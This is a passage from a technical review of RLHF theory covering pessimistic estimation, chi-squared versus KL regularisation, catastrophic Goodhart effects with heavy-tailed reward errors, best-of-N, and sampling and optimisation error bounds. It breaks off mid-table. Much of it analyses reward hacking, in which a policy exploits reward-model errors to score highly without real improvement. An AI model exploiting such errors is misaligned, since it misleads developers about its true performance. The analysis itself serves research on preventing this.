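The true reward of the chosen policy is at least its own lower bound. That lower bound is at least as high as the comparison policy's, or the method would have picked the comparison policy. The comparison policy's lower bound is in turn no more than 2b(μ) below its true reward. Putting these together,

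J(μ) − J(π) ≤ 2b(μ).

If the margin is C · e, the suboptimality is at most 2C(μ) · e, which does not depend on the trained policy's coverage. In the example, B has a wide margin because it appeared in one comparison, while A has a narrow one. The pessimistic method therefore picks A whether or not B won its comparison.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic version of their estimator has a suboptimality of order √((d + log(1/δ))/M) on the problems where the greedy policy fails. Their theorem requires a reward that is linear in known features, bounded features and weights, Bradley–Terry labels, and comparisons that cover the optimal policy. Pessimism ensures only that the policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover, including the reference policy, so it cannot help a developer reach excellent answers that are missing from the data.

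Turning this into a training method for language models is harder because the margin for a linear reward can be calculated from the feature covariance, but no comparably simple formula exists for a whole network. Zhu and colleagues suggested that regularisation during policy training could provide the pessimism, as in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Later work disputes that the usual regulariser, a KL penalty, is strong enough.

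### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a penalty on the chi-squared divergence supplies pessimism and a KL penalty does not. The algebra behind this is short. Suppose that training maximises the estimated reward minus β · C(π)². Then

J(μ) − J(π) ≤ C(μ) · e + β · C(μ)² + [C(π) · e − β · C(π)²].

The expression in brackets is the trained policy's reward error minus its penalty. The error grows linearly with the policy's coverage C(π) and the penalty grows quadratically, so the bracket is at most e²/(4β), which again doesn't depend on C(π). Setting β to e/(2C(μ)) gives a total of 2C(μ) · e, the same as with explicit pessimism.

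With a KL penalty the bracket would be C(π) · e − β · D(π), which has no upper limit, because C can be 10,000 while D is 0.22. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was before training, compared with about 1 + R/β times under the chi-squared penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

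Huang and colleagues built the chi-squared penalty into DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), with β(π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)), and clips the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. χPO keeps the logarithm because the derivation requires a penalty that never drives an answer's probability to exactly zero. The method therefore corresponds to a mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties.

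One comparison of the two methods uses a problem with one prompt and four answers. The reference policy gives answer 0 half the time, answers 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2M) each, and answer 3 the rest of the time. There are two possible reward functions, and both give answer 0 a reward of ½ and answer 3 a reward of 0. One gives answer 1 a reward of 1 and answer 2 a reward of 0, and the other swaps these two rewards. With M comparisons, there is roughly a 13% chance that neither answer 1 nor answer 2 ever appears. Both functions then fit the data equally well, so the fitted reward model may match the wrong one.

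Take M = 100 and β = 0.1, and suppose the fit has wrongly given answer 2 the high reward. The formulas for the two optimal policies then give these results:

| | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer 0 (true reward ½) | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Probability of answer 2 (true reward 0) | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Shortfall against always giving answer 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

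DPO does worse than no training. A larger β helps, but even the best value here leaves a shortfall of about 0.08, because a small β lets DPO shift probability to the unseen answer and a large one keeps it too close to the reference policy. Huang and colleagues extend the example to one in which DPO does poorly at every β. They also observe that the example reproduces a known oddity of DPO training, in which both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dataset become less likely. In the table, answer 0 loses probability although it wins its comparisons with answer 3, because the policy has moved to an answer that nobody compared.

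Their theorem for χPO guarantees, with probability 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

J(μ) − J(π) ≤ V · exp(2R) · C(μ) · √(log(|Π|/δ) / M),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V is the largest difference between two implicit rewards that the class allows. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels, pairs of answers drawn independently from the reference policy, and a policy class that contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. Since exp(2R) is about 22,000 at R = 5, and the class of all settings of a large network is enormous, the result describes how the loss scales and does not provide a usable figure.

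The guarantee also requires tuning β to C(μ), which nobody knows in advance. Choosing β without knowing C(μ) replaces C(μ) with C(μ)² in the guarantee. Huang and colleagues show that when the policy class comes from a class of reward models, a single β achieves the better rate against every comparison policy, but they do not know how to find that β from data.

Other researchers had instead proposed adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO's loss so that the policy keeps imitating the reference policy's answers. Their proofs require the policy class to be convex, which is not true of language models. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the method can fail on the same kind of problem as DPO.

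Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences can be cyclic, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. A self-play version of χPO has a guarantee in that setting, but the data must also cover policies near the comparison policy.

### Errors with heavy tails

The bound C · e assumes that the reward error has a finite mean square. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine the effect of a KL penalty when the proxy reward sometimes takes extreme values. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise.

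"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward of the reference policy's answers is heavy-tailed, there are distributions of answers with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof takes the answers whose proxy reward is above some level t and raises their total probability to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rose, and for a heavy tail it vanishes as t grows.

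Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy can gain at least 10 points of proxy reward by giving answers with errors above 10,000 one time in a thousand, which requires a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference policy. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t), this strategy would need about 10 nats however large t was.

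A second theorem shows that in the light-tailed case, a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded average proxy reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result from distributions of scores to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

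The chi-squared divergence would detect such a policy. In the 1/t³ example, e is finite, at 1.7, and the coverage coefficient C is 1,000 for the first policy and 10,000 for the second, so C rises as the KL divergence falls.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They find similar results when they replace the KL penalty with a threshold and keep only answers whose proxy reward exceeds it. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting level if the errors are heavy-tailed, but grows if they are sufficiently light-tailed. Both results require the true reward and error to be independent, a condition Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. For instance, a reward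 model that favours long answers makes larger errors on the answers that contain more information.

Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of the heavy-tailed case in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. The first model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores were also approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but ambiguous on random tokens. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

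These tests suggest that both models have light-tailed errors, but the tests measure the distribution of the proxy reward and cannot separate the error from the true reward. A search can also miss extreme scores that reinforcement learning would find. Any reward model with a finite context window has a highest possible score, so its tail is never heavy in the strict sense. Developers can enforce a tighter limit by bounding the reward.

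The theorems establish only that catastrophic policies exist. Many policies may achieve a high penalised reward, and the training process determines which one emerges. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both grow during training than that the divergence falls towards zero. They are less optimistic about runs that hold the divergence at a target value, where they expect a policy with very large rewards to gain more by making its errors more extreme than by giving better answers.

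### How many candidates to draw

Best-of-N has no separate penalty, so N has to do two jobs. A larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, and also more likely that they include a badly overrated one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the result for a single prompt. Up to a constant factor,

J(μ) − J(best-of-N) ≤ R · C(μ)² · ln(R/e) / N + √N · e.

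The theorem assumes that true and proxy rewards lie between 0 and R, with R at least 1, and that the N candidates are independent draws from the reference policy. It also requires N to be at least a constant times C(μ)² · ln(R/e), where e is the reward model's error on the reference policy's answers to the prompt. The second term matches the coverage calculation, in which C grows as √(N/2).

With R = 1, C(μ) = 2 and e = 0.01, and ignoring the constants, the two terms balance at about N = 150, where the bound is 0.25. At N = 10,000 the bound is 1, which allows any loss. Huang and colleagues construct problems on which the loss from best-of-N does grow as √N · e, apart from logarithmic factors, so the increase is not just a weakness of the proof. They also show that for every N, some problem leaves best-of-N with a loss of order e^(2/3). If e falls by a factor of 1,000, that loss falls only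 by a factor of 100.

Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the worst-case loss of any method. For every C of at least 4 that the reference policy allows, and for any given method, there is a true reward and a reward model with error e for which the method loses at least C(μ) · e/4 against a comparison policy μ whose coverage coefficient is at most C. For example, a reward model with an error of 0.01 can leave a loss of 0.25 against a policy with a coverage coefficient of 100, however the developer uses it. Low error on the training data therefore does not guarantee low regret. Given this lower bound, the pessimistic bound of 2C(μ) · e is within a factor of 8 of the best possible in the worst case.

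Best-of-N can reach this rate under a stricter condition, which replaces C(μ)² with the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probability of an answer to the reference policy's. This maximum may be exponentially larger than the average ratio. For the general case, Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty when selecting an answer, without changing the model's weights.

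The method draws N answers and finds the threshold λ at which the average of max(score − λ, 0)/β equals 1. It then draws fresh answers and accepts each with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. For example, if four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 and β is 0.2, the threshold is about 0.33. If the fresh answers have the same mix of scores, the method returns the four kinds of answer 71%, 21%, 8% and 0% of the time, whereas best-of-4 on the original answers would always return the one that scored 0.9. A single extreme score therefore gains only limited weight, and drawing more candidates does not increase that weight much.

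With β set near e/C(μ), the loss is of order C(μ) · e, which matches the lower limit. This takes roughly R · C(μ)/e candidates, or about 200 in the example above, so the method needs little more computation than a well-tuned best-of-N. Beyond that number, the guarantee does not weaken as N grows, though actual performance may still decline if it started above the guaranteed level. The right β again depends on e and C(μ), which the developer cannot observe. Huang and colleagues argue that β is still easier to tune than N, because using too many candidates does not weaken the guarantee.

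### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

The methods so far take the data as fixed, but developers can also lower C by asking labellers to compare answers from the policy they are training. If a fraction *a* of the answers in the new training data comes from the current policy, on the prompts it will face, no answer can be more than 1/*a* times as common under the policy as in the data, so C is at most 1/√*a*. If that fraction is 10%, C is at most 3.2, even if it was 10,000 before.

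The new labels help only after developers refit the reward model, because e is now the error on the new mixture of answers. If the old model overrated an answer that the policy has learned to give, that mistake raises e until refitting corrects it. The limit on C applies to the policy that supplied the answers, but training against the refitted reward model produces a new policy, which may move away from the data again. Developers therefore have to repeat the process.

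Fresh comparisons can also make the loss shrink faster when the objective includes a KL penalty. Suppose that training finds the exact optimum of the penalised proxy objective. Its penalised suboptimality is then exactly β times its KL divergence from the true optimum. When the reward errors are small compared with β, this is approximately

(variance of s − r over the trained policy's answers) / (2β).

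The loss therefore depends on the squared error. With β = 0.1 and errors whose standard deviation is 0.02, the loss is about 0.002, a tenth of that standard deviation. The error variance is taken over the trained policy's own answers, so comparisons of those answers reduce it directly. As the policy changes less between rounds, the answers from one round become a good sample of the answers in the next. If comparisons came only from the reference policy, the bound on their error would have to be multiplied by the coverage coefficient to bound this variance.

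Finding the best policy requires data that covers more than the trained policy. If neither the reference policy nor the current policy ever gives an excellent answer, labellers never see one, and the data still covers the comparison policy poorly. Methods that collect data online therefore often favour uncertain answers, the opposite of pessimism. If the policy tries an overrated answer, continuing labels provide a comparison that corrects the reward model, whereas with a fixed dataset the loss is permanent. Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper on chi-squared penalties mentions one online method that reverses the sign of the supervised fine-tuning term added to DPO. It has guarantees for general policy classes without the convexity condition that the offline version needs.

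Xiong and colleagues prove finite-sample guarantees for the KL-penalised objective with fixed data, online data and a mixture of the two. The main obstacle to online collection is that every round needs new labels, which Huang and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive in many settings.

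## Sampling error from finite prompts and rollouts

Even with a perfect reward model, developers could not measure a policy's objective exactly, because they have only n prompts and draw only k answers (rollouts) to each. Tang and colleagues bound this sampling error. Their theorem adds it to the reward-error bound C · e and to the error from clipping the KL penalty.

### Hoeffding's inequality, applied twice

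By Hoeffding's inequality, if N independent quantities each lie in an interval of width w, their average is within w · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ.

Each rollout contributes its score minus β times the log-ratio ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), whose average over the policy's answers is the KL divergence. Scores lie between 0 and 1 in this analysis, but the log-ratio has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. Developers often clip the log-ratio at a threshold τ, replacing values above τ with τ and values below −τ with −τ. Each contribution then lies between −βτ and 1 + βτ, so w = 1 + 2βτ.

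The proof first holds the prompts fixed and applies the inequality to the nk rollouts. This limits the distance between the measured objective and the value that infinitely many rollouts per prompt would give. It then applies the inequality to the n prompts, each with its exact average over answers. Allowing each step a failure probability of δ/2 and adding the two results gives

sampling error ≤ (1 + 2βτ) · [√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nk))].

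More rollouts shrink only the second square root. With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the bracket is 0.094 for one rollout per prompt and stays above 0.047 however many rollouts are added. Using 4,000 prompts with one rollout each would reduce it to 0.047. For example, if a policy scores 0.9 on coding questions and 0.5 on medical ones, and users ask both equally often, its true average is 0.70. If 55% of the sampled prompts are about coding, unlimited rollouts give a score of 0.72.

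The second step can be skipped. The average contribution of a prompt's k rollouts also lies in an interval of width w, and these averages are independent across prompts, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality once to the n averages. This gives w · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is smaller than the published bound for every k. In the example, the bracket becomes 0.043, even with one rollout per prompt.

### Clipping the log-ratio

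A lower τ reduces the bound on sampling error but changes the objective. Tang and colleagues show that the resulting bias is at most β times the average amount by which the absolute log-ratio exceeds τ. For a fixed τ, this average depends only on the policy, so more prompts or rollouts do not reduce it.

The bias usually makes a policy look better than it is. A trained policy mostly gives answers that training made more likely, so the extreme log-ratios tend to be positive, and clipping them understates the penalty. If training maximises the clipped objective, it can favour answers whose penalty is understated. With β = 0.1, a policy that always gives an answer to which the reference policy assigns a probability of one in a trillion has a penalty of 2.8 without clipping, more than any possible gain in score. Clipping at τ = 7.8 reduces the penalty to 0.78, so always giving that answer would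 improve the objective if its score were 0.8 above the reference average.

The best τ minimises the sum of the sampling and bias bounds. Raising τ by a small amount h increases the sampling bound by 2βh times the bracket, which Tang and colleagues call α. It also lowers the bias bound by βh times the share of answers whose log-ratios exceed τ in absolute value. The sum is smallest when this share equals 2α, so τ should be the (1 − 2α) quantile of the absolute log-ratio, whatever the value of β.

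The table applies this rule with δ = 0.05. The share clipped depends only on n and k. The other columns also assume that β = 0.1 and that the log-ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 5 nats, which requires their variance to be 10.

| Prompts, n | Rollouts, k | Share clipped | τ | Sampling bound | Clipping bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 18.7% | 7.8 | 0.24 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 14.0% | 8.4 | 0.19 | 0.023 |
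| 10,000 | 1 | 5.9% | 9.9 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4.4% | 10.4 | 0.068 | 0.006 |

The bias decreases down the table only because the rule raises τ as the sample grows. With 35 or fewer prompts and one rollout each, 2α exceeds 1 and the rule sets τ to zero, which removes the KL penalty from the measurement.

The rule probably clips too much because it is based on a loose bound. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of the contributions, not on how much they typically vary. If their standard deviation is 0.4, the usual 95% margin of error for 1,000 prompts with one rollout each is 0.025, a tenth of the bound in the first row. Even applying Hoeffding's inequality only once would reduce the clipped share to 8.6% for 1,000 prompts and 2.7% for 10,000.

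The theorem also requires developers to set τ before drawing the sample. Tang and colleagues suggest calculating the quantile from the evaluation batch, but they call this a heuristic unless developers split the sample or extend the proof.

### Policies chosen from the data

The bound so far applies to a policy chosen before anyone drew the prompts. For a policy chosen afterwards, Tang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, which compares two probability distributions over the policy's parameters. The prior, P, must not depend on the evaluation prompts or rollouts. The posterior, Q, describes the policies that developers end up with and may depend on them in any way. The bound then has the same form as before, with ln(4/δ) replaced by

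KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(8/δ).

This divergence is the complexity term, and it measures how far the choice of parameters departs from the prior. It is separate from the KL penalty, which compares distributions over answers. The reward-error and clipping terms become averages over Q.

The proof takes the sampling error of each policy and multiplies it by a positive number λ to get F. Hoeffding's lemma, the result behind the inequality, limits the expected value of exp F over random samples for every policy. Since the prior does not depend on the sample, the same limit applies when the policy is drawn from the prior, so samples that give a much larger average are rare. On all other samples, a general inequality transfers the result to Q:

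average of F over Q ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(average of exp F over P).

Dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives the bound. The published proof has a small gap here, because the best λ depends on Q, while the preceding steps hold only for a λ fixed in advance. Repeating the argument for a grid of λ values would close the gap but add a small logarithmic term to the bound.

The complexity term is small when developers pick one of several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. With a uniform prior over the checkpoints, the term equals the logarithm of their number. For 1,000 prompts with one rollout each, choosing among 20 checkpoints raises the bracket from 0.094 to 0.127, and choosing among a million raises it to 0.194. The gap in the proof does not affect this case, because the complexity term is the same for every checkpoint and λ can be set in advance.

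This result requires the checkpoints to be independent of the evaluation sample, so developers can apply it if they train on one set of prompts and choose a checkpoint on another. If they choose using the training prompts, the penalty for selection is no longer just the logarithm of the number of checkpoints, because those prompts also shaped the checkpoints.

The theorem covers only the randomness in prompts and rollouts. It treats the reward model as fixed, so the number of comparisons, M, affects the bound only through the reward error. A held-out set of prompts can give an accurate estimate of how the reward model scores a policy without showing whether those scores are right.

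### The complexity term for a large network

To cover training itself, Tang and colleagues approximate the last stage of stochastic gradient descent as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Near a stable optimum, random gradient noise pushes the parameters away and the slope of the loss pulls them back. With a constant step size, the parameters eventually follow a Gaussian distribution around the optimum. The approximation requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction, gradient noise that is roughly constant, and a noise covariance matrix that commutes with the curvature matrix.

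If the prior is also Gaussian, the complexity term has a formula. In the simplest case, both distributions spread equally in all p parameter directions, the prior with variance v₀ and the cloud with variance v, and their centres are a distance L apart. Then

KL(Q ‖ P) = L²/(2v₀) + (p/2) · [v/v₀ − 1 − ln(v/v₀)].

The second part grows with the number of parameters. If the cloud has half the variance of the prior, each parameter adds 0.097 nats, so a model with seven billion parameters has a complexity term of at least 680 million nats. With 10,000 prompts, the prompt part of the bracket is below 0.1 only if the complexity term is below about 200 nats. For a model of this size, the two variances would have to match to within about 0.03%, even if training never moved the centre.

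Developers could centre the prior on a model trained with other prompts, which would reduce L but would not make the variances match. Training fewer parameters also helps too little, since ten million parameters with the same mismatch still add almost a million nats. Tang and colleagues' upper bound is even larger because it replaces the exact variances with limits based on the smallest and largest curvature. The parameters of large networks can usually change in many directions with almost no effect on the objective, which conflicts with the assumption that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

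Tang and colleagues do not calculate the complexity term for any language model. It could be small in principle, but their analysis gives no reason to think it is small for ordinary training with billions of parameters. The bound also applies only to the average over the cloud of parameter settings. A single setting, such as the one a developer releases, has an infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior. Algorithmic stability, the other way to bound this error, does not require a prior.

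### Dividing a budget between prompts and rollouts

If every rollout takes the same compute, the bound for a fixed compute budget is tightest with one rollout per prompt. For 10,000 rollouts in total and δ = 0.05, the bracketed term is 0.030 with 10,000 prompts and 0.062 with 1,000 prompts and ten rollouts each.

However, the first answer to a prompt often costs more than later ones. The model has to process the prompt before it can answer (prefill), and it can store the result and reuse it for further answers. It must still generate every answer token by token (decode). If a new prompt costs c₁ to process and each answer costs c₂ to generate, Tang and colleagues' bound is smallest at

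k = max{1, (c₁/c₂)^(2/3)}.

For example, if processing a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating an answer, the rule gives four rollouts per prompt. This ratio might apply to short questions about long documents. For a short prompt with a long answer, the ratio is below 1 and the rule gives one rollout.

The power of 2/3 comes from adding the separate bounds for prompts and rollouts. The tighter bound from a single application of Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on k, so it would always favour one rollout per prompt. Tang and colleagues also give a rule based on variances, which does not have this problem:

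k ≈ max{1, √((c₁/c₂) · (rollout variance / prompt variance))}.

The rollout variance measures how much contributions differ between answers to the same prompt, and the prompt variance measures how much the average contribution differs between prompts. If the two are equal and the cost ratio is eight, the rule gives about 2.8 rollouts per prompt. Using three instead of one reduces the measurement's variance by 19% for the same budget. This advantage disappears if contributions vary much less within prompts than between them.

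These rules only minimise measurement error. Some training algorithms calculate their updates by comparing several answers to the same prompt, so they cannot use k = 1.

Tang and colleagues give no rule for how many comparisons to collect. Their bound does not express the reward error or C as a function of M. They report no experiments testing their rules for clipping or dividing the budget.

### Training on prompts without labels

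Prompts are much cheaper than comparisons, and a reward model can score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) tested whether such prompts improve a policy. A short version appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

Li, Xu and Yu compared three ways of using the same preference data. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The second method fits a reward model and trains the policy on its own answers to the labelled prompts. The third also fits a reward model but trains the policy on a larger set of unlabelled prompts. They report that OpenAI used the third method for InstructGPT.

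Their theory sets β to zero and bounds the suboptimality gap by twice the sum of the worst-case reward error and a finite-prompt error. For methods that use only the stored answers, the bound also includes twice a finite-answer error. The earlier analysis of DPO instead measured the policy by its own implicit reward, so it counted the whole loss as reward error.

The proposition lists possible sources of error but does not usefully limit their size. It defines the finite-prompt error as the worst case over every reward function with values between 0 and 1. One such function is 0 on every sampled prompt and 1 on every other prompt. When the sample is a tiny share of all prompts, the finite-prompt error is therefore close to 1. The resulting bound is about 2, although no policy can lose more than 1. Li, Xu and Yu call their analysis basic and suggest a tighter one as future work.

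Their experiments used small synthetic problems without language models. In the first, each prompt was a number between 0 and 1, the policy chose among four answers, and the reward was linear in two features. The training data consisted of 20 comparisons. The second used 50 comparisons, with a list of 50 numbers as each prompt and ten possible answers. Small neural networks served as the true reward, the reward model and the policy. The table shows the average suboptimality gap over ten runs, leaving out the best and the worst, with ten unlabelled prompts for each comparison.

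| Problem | DPO | Reward model, labelled prompts | Reward model, unlabelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, policy has the reward's features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, policy has different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

The policy's own answers reduced the gap in all three settings. Unlabelled prompts reduced it only slightly in the linear problems but by more than 40% in the neural one, probably because 20 prompts cover a line fairly well while 50 prompts leave most of a 50-dimensional space empty. In the linear problem with different features, DPO closely matched the best policy near the labelled prompts, but the methods with a reward model tended to do better elsewhere.

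In the neural problem, increasing the number of unlabelled prompts from 100 to 500 helped little. The gap fell from 0.323 to 0.197 with 100 prompts and to 0.186 with 500. If finite-prompt error had caused at least half of the gap left at 100 prompts and had shrunk as 1/√n, the increase to 500 should have cut that gap by more than a quarter. It fell by only about 6%, so the remaining loss probably came mostly from the reward model or from imperfect training.

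These problems are also easier than language-model training in ways that favour unlabelled prompts. The new prompts came from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The comparisons included each of the ten answers equally often, so C could not exceed √10, or about 3.2, whatever the policy learned. Li, Xu and Yu also calculated the average over answers exactly, so there was no rollout error. A language-model developer might draw unlabelled prompts from real conversations, such as a public set of one million user prompts that Li, Xu and Yu mention. Those prompts could differ from the labelled ones, and the reward model might then score answers to them less accurately.

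## Optimisation error and the number of training steps

Developers usually stop training before the measured objective reaches its maximum, which leaves an optimisation error. The number of training steps, T, also affects the generalisation gap, because each further step can fit the policy more closely to the n sampled prompts. Li and colleagues bound both effects using algorithmic stability.

### How stability limits the generalisation gap

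Suppose a developer trains a policy on n prompts, then replaces one of them with a new prompt and trains again from scratch. The training method is uniformly stable at level h if the objective on every possible prompt changes by at most h, whichever prompt the developer replaces. A method that memorised a good answer to each training prompt would not be stable, because its answer to the removed prompt could change completely.

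Stability limits the gap because the old and new prompts are random draws from the same distribution, so on average the first policy does as well on the old prompt as the second does on the new one. The two policies differ by at most h on the new prompt, so the first policy's average performance on that prompt, which it never saw, is within h of its average on the old one. The version of this bound that holds with probability 1 − δ multiplies h by logarithmic factors and adds a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n).

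### One argument for both errors

Li and colleagues bound the concentration, optimisation and generalisation errors separately. The concentration error is the difference between the optimal policy's true objective value and the highest objective value measurable on the sample.

Training uses the true reward instead of comparisons, and this reward is linear, θ*·φ(x, y). The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where dividing all rewards by β has set β to 1. The gradient of the measured objective is then

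V(θ)(θ* − θ),

where V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features of the policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts.

At θ = θ* this gradient is zero on every individual prompt, so the truly optimal policy is also optimal on any set of training prompts. A small sample can leave some weights undetermined, but it cannot give a worse policy a higher measured objective than the optimal one. The optimal policy therefore attains the highest measured objective, and because it is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the concentration error.

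The remaining danger is that new prompts involve features that the training prompts did not test. The feature-coverage assumption limits this by requiring that, for any answer to any prompt, the part of its features outside the directions that V covers shrinks in length at least as fast as 1/n.

Under this assumption, a small gradient means the policy is nearly optimal. The error in the weights along the tested directions is at most the gradient's length divided by the smallest positive eigenvalue of V. Because features barely extend beyond those directions, the weights give every answer nearly the right score. Policies that give answers similar scores also give them similar probabilities, so their objective values are similar on every prompt.

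The same argument bounds both errors. Comparing the trained policy with an exact maximum bounds the optimisation error. Comparing two policies whose training sets differ in one prompt bounds the stability level, because replacing one prompt changes the gradient by at most a constant divided by n. Longer training shrinks the gradient and so lowers both bounds. The table omits constants and logarithms.

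| Training method | Length of the gradient | Published bound on the suboptimality gap | Bound from the exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2) |
| Gradient ascent | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) | T^(−1) + n^(−2) |
| Stochastic gradient ascent | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) + n^(−2) |

Gradient ascent uses all n prompts at every step, while the stochastic version uses one prompt drawn at random. The two terms of the published bound match when gradient ascent runs for about n² steps and the stochastic version for about n⁴.

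The last column is a direct calculation from the same assumptions, not a published theorem. With the true reward available and β = 1, a policy's suboptimality gap equals its KL divergence from the optimal policy, and that divergence is at most half the square of the largest error in the policy's scores. The published rates are weaker for two reasons. First, they add the concentration and generalisation errors, although both come from the same sample of prompts and mostly cancel. Second, the proof's formula for the divergence between two policies has a sign error, so it adds two terms that should nearly cancel. The theorem still holds despite the sign error.

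### What the coverage assumption requires

At an exact maximum, the error in the scores is at most a constant times the residual, so assuming that the residual shrinks as 1/n comes close to assuming the result.

The assumption must also hold for the worst prompt. Suppose a topic has its own feature direction and appears in one prompt in 100,000. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 training prompts include none on the topic, in which case the residual has the full length of the topic's own feature. A weaker bound holds without the assumption. Among n + 1 random prompts, at most d can contain a direction that all the others lack, so a new prompt contains one with probability at most d/(n + 1). This bound also shrinks as 1/n, but it describes a typical prompt and depends on d, whereas Li and colleagues call their rate dimension-free.

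If the prompts cover every direction, the maximum is unique and equals θ*, so an exact maximum has no suboptimality. Li and colleagues give a sufficient number of prompts for this and simulate a case with 20 perpendicular directions, one of them rare. If the rare direction appears in 1% of prompts, about 300 prompts cover all 20 directions with 95% probability, while the theorem's condition requires about 2.5 billion.

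Rare directions also slow training. A direction that appears in one of n prompts contributes only 1/n of the average covariance, so its gradient is small even when its weight is far from its true value. The published rates treat the smallest eigenvalue as a constant, so they don't show this effect.

The training procedure the theorems analyse also differs from practice. The theorems apply to the step with the smallest gradient over all n prompts, which a developer could identify only by computing this gradient at every step. Developers often keep the last step instead. Each update in the analysis also uses the exact average over all possible answers, so the analysis does not account for rollout error.

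The main simulations used 24 or 32 effective feature dimensions, between 7 and 22 training prompts (n), and two possible answers per prompt. Li and colleagues report that the suboptimality gap followed n^(−1/2), but over this range n^(−1/2) falls only from 0.38 to 0.21, and many other curves would fit. There were always fewer prompts than dimensions, so the residual could not have been small for every prompt.

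### Why more steps can improve stability

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) reached the opposite conclusion for general non-convex training, where its stability bound worsens with more steps. When training has many possible end points, two runs that differ in one prompt can approach different end points, and further steps can move the runs apart. In the setting of Li and colleagues, both runs approach the same weights. Each step of gradient ascent shrinks the error along the tested directions and leaves it unchanged along the others.

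Even here, stability worsens before it improves. An untrained policy has used no prompts, so replacing one cannot change it. Suppose a policy has a single weight that starts 1 away from its true value, and each step removes 10% of the error in one run and 11% in the other. The weights from the two runs differ by 0.01 after one step, 0.037 after ten and 0.002 after fifty. The published bound falls steadily with T, so it describes only the later decline.

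The simulations do not test this part of the theory directly. With 14 effective dimensions and 7 or 10 prompts, the suboptimality gap fell as T grew. This shows that the policy approached the optimum, but the suboptimality gap can fall whether or not the generalisation gap does.

The theorem can also describe training against a fixed reward model that is linear in the same features, with the proxy objective in place of the true one. More steps then bring the policy closer to the reward model's optimum, which reflects the reward model's errors. The reward error on the trained policy may grow faster than the optimisation error shrinks, and then stopping early improves true performance. If the policy's features cannot express the optimum, the best weights differ between prompts, and the argument for stability no longer holds.

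### Comparisons and steps in one bound

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, again analyse learning from M comparisons. They compare RLHF with DPO under Bradley–Terry labels, assuming a reward that is linear in d_r features and a policy that is log-linear in d_p features. Their suboptimality gap excludes the KL penalty, so the bounds for both methods include a term for the reward lost to that penalty. This term is at most β times the best policy's divergence from the reference policy.

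The table shows the other terms but omits constants, logarithms and a factor that grows when the comparisons give little information about some direction. The misfit is the largest error of the best linear approximation to the true reward.

| Source of error | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Finite comparisons, exact optimisation | √(d_r/M) | d_p/(βM) |
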